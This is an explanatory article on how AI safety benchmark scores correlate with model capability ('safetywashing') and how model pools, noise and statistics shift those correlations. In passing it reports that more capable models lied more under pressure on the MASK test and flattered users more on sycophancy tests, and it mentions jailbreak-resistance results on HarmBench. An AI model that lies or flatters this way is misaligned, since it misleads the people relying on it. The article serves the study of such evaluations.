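# How the choice of models and benchmarks changes measured correlations between AI safety and capability

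## How a capabilities correlation is computed and what it is used for

A capabilities correlation measures how closely a ranking of language models by general ability agrees with a ranking of the same models by a safety test. It ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the two rankings are identical, so the most capable model is also the safest on that test. At −1 one ranking is the reverse of the other. Near 0, knowing a model's general ability does not help predict its place in the safety ranking.

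Researchers compute a capabilities correlation because safety and ability are hard to tell apart in a language model. A larger model knows more facts, so it usually gives fewer false answers. A developer that reports fewer false answers may have worked on truthfulness or simply trained a larger model. If larger models always score better on a safety test, a higher score is weak evidence of separate work on safety.

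The tests are benchmarks, each of which combines one or more datasets with a metric, the rule that turns a model's responses into a single score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) repeats this definition and adds that benchmarking has historically been associated with maximising capability, whereas safety benchmarks focus on reducing risk.

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, modelling it on greenwashing, in which a company makes itself or its products look kinder to the environment than they are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to measure it in a research paper with the same main title, published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Most later uses of capabilities correlations can be compared with their design.

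*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) that accompanied the paper, applies the correlations to research priorities. It argues that safety problems which correlate strongly with capability will shrink by themselves as models improve, so safety researchers should leave those to people working on capabilities and concentrate on problems with a low or negative correlation. It adds that this is urgent because, if AI systems start to automate AI research, there may be little computing power to spare for safety, and it would be a waste to use it on goals roughly equivalent to making models smarter. A funder who took this advice would be moving money between research fields based on a few dozen correlation coefficients.

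Others have since used similar correlations to defend new benchmarks. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models make unsafe choices, argues that safety has to be a goal of its own because the benchmark's scores correlate only weakly with a popular measure of general ability.

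### The calculation, on six invented models

The calculation starts from a score matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The models in the rows make up the model pool. The six models below and their scores are invented. The first three benchmarks measure capability, and the last two measure safety.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Common sense | Ethics quiz | Sycophancy rate |
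|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 55 | 45 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 60 | 41 | 39 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 65 | 58 | 26 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 50 | 52 | 45 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 75 | 70 | 52 |
| F | 80 | 50 | 70 | 77 | 34 |

Sycophancy is the habit of repeating a user's own opinion back to them, so a high rate is bad.

The first step is to standardise the capability columns. Raw scores cannot be added up, because a score of 50 is the worst result in the common-sense column and close to the best in the maths column. Standardising subtracts the column's mean from each score and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, which gives every column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The knowledge column has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 17.08, so model E's knowledge score of 70 becomes 0.878. Its maths and common-sense scores both become 1.464.

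The next step is to find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that gives the weighted sum of scores the largest variance across models, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. These weights are the leading eigenvector of the table of correlations between benchmarks. Here knowledge and maths correlate at 0.886, and each correlates with common sense at 0.600, so the weights are 0.605 for knowledge, 0.605 for maths and 0.518 for common sense. Common sense gets the smallest weight because it correlates least with the other two. The matching eigenvalue, 2.4, is the variance of the weighted sums. Three standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the component explains 80% of it.

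Then give each model its capability score by projecting it on the component, which means multiplying its standardised scores by the weights and adding up. For model E this is 0.605 × 0.878 + 0.605 × 1.464 + 0.518 × 1.464, or 2.18. (The overall sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the analyst picks the direction in which higher means more capable.)

The last step is to compare the capability scores with each safety benchmark, after making sure that a higher safety score means a safer model. The ethics quiz is already scored this way, but the sycophancy rate has to be reversed, so that model A, with the lowest rate, gets the highest safety rank. In the next table, rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 6 is the highest.

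| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Ethics quiz rank | Sycophancy rank (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.23 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | −0.86 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −0.56 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | −0.40 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2.18 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| F | 1.87 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation, written ρ, is a correlation of ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

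ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

On the ethics quiz, each model's rank differs by one from its capability rank, so the squared differences add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. For sycophancy they add up to 60, and ρ = 1 − 360/210 = −0.71. In this invented data, the ethics quiz ranking mostly matches the capability ranking, and more capable models tend to flatter their users more. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if E led F by 30 points instead of 0.31.

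In the comments on the post by adamk and colleagues, a reader asked why they used a principal component when an average is simpler. In reply, adamk said that an average is also a weighted sum, but with equal weights, whereas the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better. He thought the principal component was more principled but suspected that averaging would lead to very similar qualitative results. The invented table supports this. Models C and D tie under equal weights, but D comes out slightly ahead under the principal component because its one bad result is on the benchmark with the smallest weight. No other model changes place.

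### What Ren and colleagues ran

Ren and colleagues applied the procedure to 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, to 27 base models. Base models have only been pretrained to predict text, while chat models have been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ren and colleagues report the chat-model results by default and write that the base-model results generally do not differ markedly.

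All the models in the two main pools have openly available weights and come from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma. They range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ren and colleagues generally left out closed models because outsiders cannot easily obtain the word probabilities that some benchmarks need. When they added GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, to a recalculation on ten of the capability benchmarks, its result was clearly separate from those of all the open models. The most capable models in the main pool were therefore well below the best systems of the time.

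The capability scores are based on twelve benchmarks. Four cover everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA, Winogrande, COPA), three cover exam knowledge (MMLU, MedQA, ARC Challenge), and two cover mathematics (GSM8K, MATH). The other three are LogiQA, LAMBADA and BBH. The first principal component explains 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Chat models' capability scores range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores are relative, so Llama-3 8B's score of 1.10 only has meaning within this set of 26 models.

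A second calculation, the compute correlation, replaces the capability score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no public figure exists, Ren and colleagues estimate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. The compute correlation is a useful check because training compute does not depend on the choice of capability benchmarks. However, it provides little independent evidence, because compute and capability score correlate at 96.5% among base models, so the two calculations will usually agree.

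### How high is high

Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Among chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They argue that a supposed safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to call a distinct measurement. They treat any correlation below 40% as low.

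The 67.5% figure compares one capability benchmark with another, while a safety benchmark is compared with a composite of twelve. A composite averages out some of the noise in its parts, so correlations with it tend to be higher. In the appendix, the twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the composite at between 61.5% (MATH) and 89.7% (MedQA), or about 83% on average, but these correlations are inflated because each benchmark is part of the composite. A fair threshold for calling a safety benchmark "as entangled as a capability test" probably lies between 67.5% and 83%. The 40% line was set by convention rather than derived.

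### Results for chat models

The table gives the main results. Scores are set so that higher always means safer. Two benchmarks with weak correlations are included for contrast.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations more often | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | Picks the true answer over a common misconception more often | 81.2% | 83.1% |
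| MT-Bench | Gets better marks for conversation from another language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs (English) | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| HarmBench with GCG attack | Resists more harmful requests with an automatically generated suffix | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's view back less often | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Answers fewer questions about hazardous biology correctly | −87.5% | −91.1% |

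The first three rows are the main evidence for the argument about safetywashing. These benchmarks were proposed as tests of moral understanding, truthfulness and alignment with human preferences, but a developer could raise the score on any of them by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general capability in this way.

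Ren and colleagues class both ETHICS and sycophancy as machine ethics, but their correlations with capability are at opposite ends of the table. They suggest this is because ETHICS tests knowledge, or whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while the sycophancy test measures propensity, or what the model tends to do. They warn against relying on this or any other verbal distinction without measuring. More broadly, they argue that plausible arguments about which safety problems are separate from capability are poor predictors of the correlations.

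Some safety benchmarks correlate negatively with capability. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and its score here is inverted accuracy. A correlation of −87.5% therefore means that models with more general knowledge also tend to know more hazardous biology. Nobody could use this test to pass off a bigger model as safer, so the risk of safetywashing is small, but the test still ranks models in nearly the reverse order of their capability. Ren and colleagues describe some negative results as "low" correlations, which is right if the concern is safetywashing but misleading if the question is whether the benchmark measures something new. That depends on the size of the correlation, not its sign. Similarly, the −59.9% correlation between compute and honesty in the MASK work means that models trained with more compute tended to be less honest, so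 compute did predict honesty in that pool.

Ren and colleagues sometimes use correlations for individual datasets to judge a whole line of research. One example is scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. Two datasets common in its experiments, GPQA and QuALITY, correlate with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%, and Ren and colleagues conclude that methods developed on them tend to be repackaged capability work. These correlations are based only on models' accuracy on the questions. GPQA's creators wanted difficult questions so that others could test ways of getting reliable answers from a stronger system, and a correlation across models cannot show whether any of them work.

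These are results of 2024, for models that their developers have long since replaced. They describe how 26 particular systems ranked.

### Limits that its users acknowledge

Ren and colleagues state that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Their main recommendation is that every new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. They also recommend that developers reassess correlations regularly as new training techniques come in.

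The spread of scores on a benchmark also matters. If all models score nearly the same, a developer has little improvement to advertise, even if the correlation is perfect. Ren and colleagues therefore discuss both correlation and "slope", which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises. One commenter on the post pointed out that slope mostly reflects how much the benchmark's scores vary across models, and adamk agreed that variance would have been the more natural description.

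In the same discussion, a reader, shash42, objected that newer models are more capable and their developers have also had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. shash42 added that if developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive with no change to the test, and that someone who wanted a low correlation for a benchmark could get one by choosing models with the right safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that nobody should read a correlation as an intrinsic link between capability and a safety benchmark. He wrote that it depends on the capability benchmarks and the set of models, and he did not claim that it would persist for more capable models. He thought the method made most sense within a single class of models trained with the same mix of techniques.

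The post itself includes one such shift, in TruthfulQA, which had seemed less tied to scale among weaker models. It defends correlations only as a starting point for asking which safety problems will remain after the next increase in scale. That claim is easier to support than the verdicts on whole research areas.

### Choices the method leaves open

Anyone who repeats the calculation has to settle the following points, and can settle each of them in more than one reasonable way.

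- Which models to include. The pool can be open or closed, chat or base, large or small. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives a warning from two safety benchmarks for AI agents: their correlation was −0.64 across 7 models and +0.02 across 18.
- Which benchmarks define capability, and how to combine them. Besides twelve benchmarks and a principal component, researchers have used training compute, as in the MASK work, or ratings from human votes on chatbot answers, as in *PropensityBench*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that fits one capability number per model, with the caveat that a model can lead in coding and trail in other domains.
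- Which safety benchmarks to test. Ren and colleagues skipped areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency and the detection of hidden triggers planted in a model. One benchmark cannot safely stand in for another, either: *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that benchmarks labelled with the same safety concept rank models much less consistently than benchmarks labelled with the same capability concept.
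- Which metric to take from each benchmark. Discrim-Eval, a test for discrimination, yields a separate figure for each comparison between social groups, and Ren and colleagues took the largest.
- How to prompt the models. For TruthfulQA MC1 the evaluation software first shows the model a few ordinary questions with answers, none of them misleading. A different opening could change the scores, and possibly the ranking.
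- Which correlation coefficient to use. Spearman's looks only at order, while Pearson's, the usual alternative, also responds to the size of the gaps between models. The choice comes up twice, because Ren and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations between the capability benchmarks as a step towards the principal component.

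## Why the correlation moves: the statistical reasons

Two teams can measure how the same safety benchmark correlates with capabilities and report correlations that differ by several tenths, even if neither team makes a mistake. Six statistical mechanisms can produce such a gap.

Testing more models reduces sampling error, and it also reduces the dependence between models of one family if the new models come from new developers. But a narrow range of capability, mixed populations, measurement error and a switch to a different capability score can distort a correlation across a thousand models as much as one across twenty.

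Most of the formulas below are for Pearson correlations. A Spearman correlation is a Pearson correlation of ranks, so the formulas apply to it approximately, though the bound for a changed capability score applies exactly.

### Sampling error

Anyone who tests 26 models could have tested a different 26, and the correlation would have come out somewhat differently. The usual way to estimate how differently is the Fisher transformation, after the statistician Ronald Fisher. It turns a correlation r into

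z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

Across repeated samples, z has a nearly normal distribution, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Converting the values 1.96 standard errors below and above z back into correlations gives a 95% interval. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a medical-imaging paper, uses the same method for Spearman correlations.

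Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40. If a safety benchmark has an observed correlation of 0.40 with capability across 26 models, its Fisher z is 0.424, with a standard error of 1/√23, or 0.209. The 95% interval runs from 0.015 to 0.832 for z, and from 0.01 to 0.68 for the correlation. The lower end is almost no relation to capability, and the upper end is about the average correlation between two capability benchmarks in the same study (67.5%). Twenty-six models are therefore too few to show whether a benchmark with a correlation near 0.40 is separate from capability.

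High correlations are estimated more precisely. TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 has an interval of about 0.62 to 0.91, all of it above the cutoff. CrowS-Pairs, at 0.285, has a much wider interval of −0.12 to 0.61. Sampling error therefore casts more doubt on the claim that some benchmarks are separate from capability than on the claim that others track it.

These intervals are slightly too narrow for rank correlations. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a larger variance for z, (1 + 0.5r²)/(n − 3), for correlation measures that resist outliers. With that variance, the interval around 0.40 just includes zero, and the interval around 0.81 widens to 0.58–0.92.

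Correlations measured on very few models are imprecise. The correlation of −0.64 across 7 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* has an interval of −0.94 to 0.22. That range includes the +0.02 found with 18 models. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many models. Even with 100 models, a correlation of 0.40 has an interval of 0.22 to 0.55.

The calculation also assumes that the models are independent random draws from a larger population. Researchers use the models available to them, often several from one developer, so the interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the real uncertainty.

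### Range restriction

The correlation between capability and safety scores depends on how much the models differ in capability. In a pool that runs from tiny models to very large ones, capability varies a lot compared with everything else that affects a safety score. Among frontier models (the most capable of their time), capability varies little while the other influences vary as much as before, so the correlation is lower even though the relation between capability and safety is the same.

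Universities have the same problem with admission tests, because they see the later grades only of the applicants they admitted. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction in the form that the psychologist Thorndike presented. Turned round, it predicts the correlation r′ in a restricted pool from the correlation r in the full one:

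r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where u is the standard deviation of capability in the restricted pool divided by the standard deviation in the full pool. If r is 0.80 and the restricted pool has half the spread, r′ is 0.40/√(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.55. With a quarter of the spread it is 0.20/√(0.36 + 0.04), or 0.32. That would count as low under the 40% rule.

Spread ratios of this size are easy to reach. The capability scores of Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models have a standard deviation of 3.03. Among the top 13 models, the standard deviation is 1.43, so the spread ratio u is 0.47 and a correlation of 0.80 would fall to about 0.53. Among the top eight, from Mixtral 8x22B down to Yi 34B, u is 0.35 and the correlation would fall to about 0.42. With only eight models, the sampling error is also large, and the interval around 0.42 runs from −0.40 to 0.87.

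Conversely, if adding very weak and very strong models doubles the spread of a pool with a correlation of 0.40, the formula predicts that the correlation will rise to 0.66. Someone could therefore make a benchmark look more or less separate from capability by leaving out small models or adding them.

Adding more frontier models makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to the correlation across the full range of models. A correlation of 0.32 across 1,000 frontier models would have a confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.37, still far from the full-range correlation of 0.80. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of models.

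The formula has three assumptions:

- The relation between capability and safety is a straight line.
- Safety scores scatter equally around that line at every level of capability.
- The researcher selected models on the capability score itself.

The last assumption often fails. Ren and colleagues selected models mainly for openness, which was associated with lower capability at the time. Pfaffel and colleagues call selection on another variable indirect range restriction, and the formula for it also uses that variable's correlations with the two scores. The assumption of a linear relationship is doubtful too. If a safety behaviour appears only above some level of capability, a pool of strong models could show a higher correlation than the full pool.

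Differences in range also make correlations vary between studies. Restricting the range lowers correlations and adds artificial variation between them, according to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, which combines studies of how well ability tests predict job performance. Two teams could report correlations of 0.55 and 0.32 for the same safety benchmark just because one team's models were more alike in capability.

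### Models from the same family

The 26 chat models come from eight developers. Alibaba made eight, all Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. Meta made five, Mistral and the Falcon team made three each, Google, 01.AI and DeepSeek made two each, and Databricks made one. Models in the same family probably share much of their training data and safety training, so the eighth Qwen1.5 model adds less information than the first model from a new developer.

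Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the number of interviews by a design effect. For models, this gives

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC),

where n is the number of models and m is the number per family. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in a score that lies between families. At an ICC of 0 the models of a family are no more alike than strangers. At 1 they are identical.

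If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5, the eight Qwen1.5 models count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent models. The family could never count as more than 1/ICC, or 2, however many more sizes Alibaba released. New models therefore add little unless they come from new developers.

The formula assumes families of equal size. When sizes differ, m should be the family size averaged over models. In this pool that is 4.6, because so many of the models are in the Qwen1.5 family. The table shows the effect on the intervals from the Fisher transformation.

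| ICC | Effective number of models | Interval around 0.40 | Interval around 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 15.1 | −0.14 to 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | −0.34 to 0.84 | 0.33 to 0.96 |

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic, because this form of the design effect is meant for averages. For the slope of a regression line, which is closely related to a correlation, the formula multiplies the ICC of the capability scores by the ICC of the part of the safety scores that capability does not explain. The published capability scores have an ICC of only about 0.15, because most of these developers released both small and large models. If the second ICC were 0.5, the product would be about 0.07, and the 26 models would count as about 20 independent ones.

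That milder figure holds only if capability and safety are related in the same way in every family. If some developers' models become safer with size and others' do not, the loss is larger, and the pooled correlation may not describe any one developer's models.

### Mixed populations

The following nine models are invented. Each developer has three, listed from least to most capable.

| Developer | Capability scores | Safety scores |
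|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Z | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each developer, more capable models are always less safe, so the correlation is −1. Across all nine models, it is +0.80. This could happen if larger models flatter their users more, but the developers with the most capable models train the most against flattery.

The correlation reverses because the differences between developers are large enough to outweigh the trend within each one. The covariance in the whole pool is the average covariance within developers plus the covariance between the developers' averages. Here the first part is −0.67 and the second is 6, which gives 5.33. Both scores have a variance of 6.67, so the pooled correlation is 5.33/6.67, or 0.80.

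This is Simpson's paradox, also called Robinson's paradox when the scores are continuous (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013). Their paper, *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, cites a simulation in which a complete reversal occurred in 1.67% of randomly generated tables, so it is uncommon but not extremely rare. The rate among real model scores could be quite different, because they are not random tables.

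Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) point out in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* that controlling for a third variable can weaken or strengthen an association as well as reverse it. The third variable could be the developer, the release date or the type of safety training.

The correlation then depends partly on the mix of developers in the pool. Without developer Z, the correlation in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.54. With developer X alone, it is −1. Adding a hundred more models in the same proportions would only make the pooled estimate of about 0.80 more precise.

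Even a stable correlation across models cannot show what would happen to one model's safety score if its developer made it more capable and changed nothing else. The correlation compares systems that different companies built at different times with different methods. Kievit and colleagues give a parallel from psychology: people who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but a given person who speeds up makes more mistakes.

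The advice to leave highly correlated safety problems to capability researchers relies on safety improving as models improve, but the correlation only describes differences between existing models. Comparing models of different sizes within one family comes closer to testing this, because they share more of their training. A direct test would be to train versions of one model that differ only in capability and run the safety benchmark on each.

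Kievit and colleagues also warn against assuming that the trend within groups is the causal one. When the trend reverses within groups, the pooled correlation is not enough on its own, but several causal explanations may still fit the data. The pooled correlation may still be useful to someone who only wants to predict the safety score of a model from an unknown developer.

### Measurement error and ceilings

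Benchmark scores contain noise. A model may answer the same question differently on another day, the benchmark may have few questions, and the judge that marks the answers may be inconsistent. Noise changes how the models rank and usually moves the correlation towards zero.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. If the errors on the two measures are unrelated, then

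observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of capability score × reliability of safety score).

This formula goes back to Charles Spearman. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives it in the form researchers use to correct for noise.

Suppose a safety benchmark has 200 questions and the average model passes 70% of them. If each answer is an independent draw, a score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, noise makes up 42% of their variance, so the reliability is 0.58. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.95, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.58), or 0.59. A benchmark of 2,000 questions would have a reliability of about 0.93, and the same true correlation would appear as 0.75.

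A short, noisy safety benchmark can appear less correlated with capability than a long one on the same subject. Removing this bias requires more questions, repeated runs or better marking, because testing more models does not remove it.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula undoes the loss, but the result can be unstable. In one of Moss's illustrations, an observed correlation of 0.60 with both reliabilities at 0.50 gives a corrected value of 1.2, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Moss cuts the interval off at 1 and gets 0.84 to 1, whereas the usual method gives 0.95 to 1 because it treats the reliabilities as exactly known. Anyone who corrects a capabilities correlation should therefore account for uncertainty in the reliabilities.

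The errors may also be related. If a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark both use multiple-choice questions, a model that handles the format badly loses points on both. This can raise the observed correlation, and the formula does not account for this.

Reliability itself depends on the pool, because a narrower pool has smaller real differences but the same amount of noise. The Kelley-Otis formula, which *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses for supervisors' ratings of employees, describes the link:

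reliability in the full pool = 1 − u² × (1 − reliability in the restricted pool).

Here u is the ratio for the spread of the score in question. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 in the full pool, its reliability falls to 0.60 when the spread of its scores halves. When a researcher has selected models on the measured capability score and starts from the observed correlation, the range-restriction formula already accounts for this loss of reliability, so correcting for it separately would count it twice.

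A ceiling is a more extreme case, because when nearly every model gets full marks, there is almost no ranking left to correlate. *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* reports expert ratings of chatbots' answers to 36 questions on three criteria. For ChatGPT, whose marks varied, the criteria correlated at 0.41 to 0.47. Claude missed the top mark only three times on each criterion, on different questions for each, and its correlations were all −0.09. These correlations are across questions, but the same thing can happen across models when almost all of them refuse almost every harmful request. A correlation near zero is then weak evidence that safety is separate from capability, and only a harder test could settle the question.

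### A different capability score

Researchers can also keep the models and the safety benchmark and change only the capability score, for example by dropping some benchmarks, adding a coding test or using training compute instead. Even when the old and new capability scores correlate strongly with each other, their correlations with the safety benchmark can differ more than one might expect.

Let r be the correlation between safety and the old capability score, and c the correlation between the two capability scores. The correlation between safety and the new capability score must lie between

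r × c − √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) and r × c + √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)).

*when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a short proof of these limits. The proof standardises all three scores, then splits the safety score and the new capability score each into a part that the old capability score predicts and a remainder. The predicted parts contribute r × c to the correlation between the safety score and the new capability score. The remainders contribute √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) times their own correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1. *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009) derives the same limits from the rule that the determinant of a correlation matrix cannot be negative.

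With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the product is 0.54 and the square root is √(0.64 × 0.19), or 0.35, so the new correlation can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. That range runs from low to very high, even though the two capability scores agree closely.

The bound needs no assumption about the distribution of the scores, but all three correlations must come from the same models. It guarantees that the new correlation is positive if r and c are both positive and r² + c² is greater than 1. As *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* notes, if one correlation is 0.6, the other has to exceed 0.8 to guarantee this. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) derives the ranges that guarantee other levels of correlation, with the aim of linking variables from separate studies.

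Ren and colleagues' published figures give realistic values of c, the correlation between a substitute capability measure and the composite score. For the chat models, the composite's correlation with TruthfulQA is 0.81. Using MATH alone as the capability score (c = 0.615) could give a correlation anywhere from 0.04 to 0.96, and using MedQA alone (c = 0.897) could give one from 0.47 to 0.99. Even replacing the composite with training compute (c = 0.965 among base models) could change a correlation of 0.60 to anything from 0.37 to 0.79.

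Most real changes will be smaller than this. The post on LessWrong shows that, if nothing else is known about the three variables, the expected value of the new correlation is the product r × c, or 0.54 in the first example. The correlation would reach the bottom of the range only if whatever the new capability score adds were perfectly negatively correlated with the part of safety that the old score left unexplained.

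A weaker version of that is plausible. Suppose the new score gives more weight to coding, and the models that specialise in coding have had less safety training. The remainders would then correlate negatively, and the new correlation would fall below 0.54. The bound does not depend on the number of models, so adding more does not narrow the range. Finding where the correlation lies in that range requires recalculating it with the new capability score.

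## Comparing base and chat models within one study

Ren and colleagues ran their analysis on both base and chat models, which directly shows how much correlations change with the choice of models. Their claim that the analysis generally "does not change markedly" with base models is mostly true of their verdicts on which benchmarks are open to safetywashing, but many of the correlations behind those verdicts do change markedly, and some change sign.

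Every chat model has a base counterpart of the same family and size, and the base pool has one extra model, Yi 9B. For Gemma and Mistral 7B, the chat models have slightly later version numbers. The two pools therefore share developers, model sizes and most of their pretraining, and differ mainly in chat training.

### Correlations that hold

All values are percentages, and a higher score always counts as safer.

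| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's view back less often | −65.6 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, all subjects | Answers fewer questions on hazardous subjects correctly | −90.6 | −88.6 |
| QuALITY | Answers more questions about long texts correctly | 90.5 | 88.8 |
| GPQA | Answers more graduate-level science questions correctly | 80.4 | 77.7 |
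| ANLI | Draws more correct inferences from texts that people wrote to fool older models | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations more often | 70.3 | 82.2 |

Answers on all these benchmarks except sycophancy are scored as right or wrong. Chat training probably changes how a model replies more than what it knows, which would explain why the correlations are similar for base and chat models. The similarity is more surprising for sycophancy, because base models haven't been trained to please users. The two sycophancy correlations agree to within about one point, but this is partly luck, since with 27 models the 95% interval around −65.6 runs from about −83 to −37.

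### Correlations that change

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Base | Chat | Change, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | −31.6 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Falls back on stereotypes less often when the text gives no answer | 30.8 | −37.3 | 2.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI, violations | Commits fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | 8.3 | −52.9 | 2.3 |
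| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | Responds safely to requests for help with cyberattacks more often | −19.6 | 40.4 | 2.1 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists more harmful requests | −79.2 | −31.4 | 2.6 |
| IFEval | Follows more checkable instructions, such as word counts | 16.6 | 57.8 | 1.7 |

Ren and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the last column is calculated from their published correlations. It shows the difference between the two Fisher-transformed correlations, divided by the standard error of that difference, √(1/24 + 1/23), or 0.292. If chat training had no effect on a correlation, sampling error would push this figure above 1.96 about one time in twenty. Sampling error alone could easily explain the change in IFEval. The figures for the other five changes are above 1.96, but not far above it.

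These six also come from an appendix that reports more than 70 capabilities correlations for both populations, so three or four would cross the significance threshold by chance even if nothing had changed. If shared model families reduce each pool to the equivalent of 20 independent models, BBQ and HarmBench still cross the threshold, MACHIAVELLI falls almost exactly on it, and CrowS-Pairs and MITRE fall below it. However, when the same models appear in both pools, some of the sampling error cancels out when the correlations are compared, so the true standard error is probably smaller than 0.292. Calculating it exactly would require each model's safety scores before and after chat training.

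The BBQ reversal may also rest on a copying error. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of −37.3 for chat models on both BBQ's ambiguous questions and another test, Simple Cooccurrence Bias. The match could be a coincidence. If one entry is wrong, the BBQ entry is more likely to be the correct one, because the main text also gives −37.3 for BBQ, along with a negative compute correlation (−17.5). The reversal is still weak evidence until someone recomputes the BBQ value.

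The difference between base and chat models is best supported on HarmBench. Ren and colleagues report 28 HarmBench results, covering seven subject groupings and four ways of making a harmful request: plainly or with one of three kinds of jailbreak. The base correlation is negative in all 28, and the chat correlation is always higher. In one case the chat correlation is positive, at 7.3. Eleven of the 28 differences exceed 1.96 standard errors. The results overlap because the same models answer many of the same requests, but the pattern appears with all four ways of making the request.

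Whether these changes are "marked" depends on what is being judged. Ren and colleagues judge safetywashing by whether a correlation is positive and above 40%. Only two of the six benchmarks cross that line, IFEval clearly and MITRE by 0.4 points. The claim is therefore reasonable if it refers to those verdicts, but not if it refers to whether a benchmark measures something separate from capability. Ranking base models by resistance to human-written jailbreaks nearly reverses their capability order, while among chat models resistance is only loosely related to capability.

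### Whether the capability ranking is responsible

Ren and colleagues computed capability scores separately for base and chat models, so a correlation could also differ between the two groups just because the models rank differently on capability.

Across the 26 matched pairs, the models rank in much the same order on the published base and chat scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The largest changes are five places, with Qwen1.5 110B falling from second to seventh and DeepSeek 7B rising from twentieth to fifteenth.

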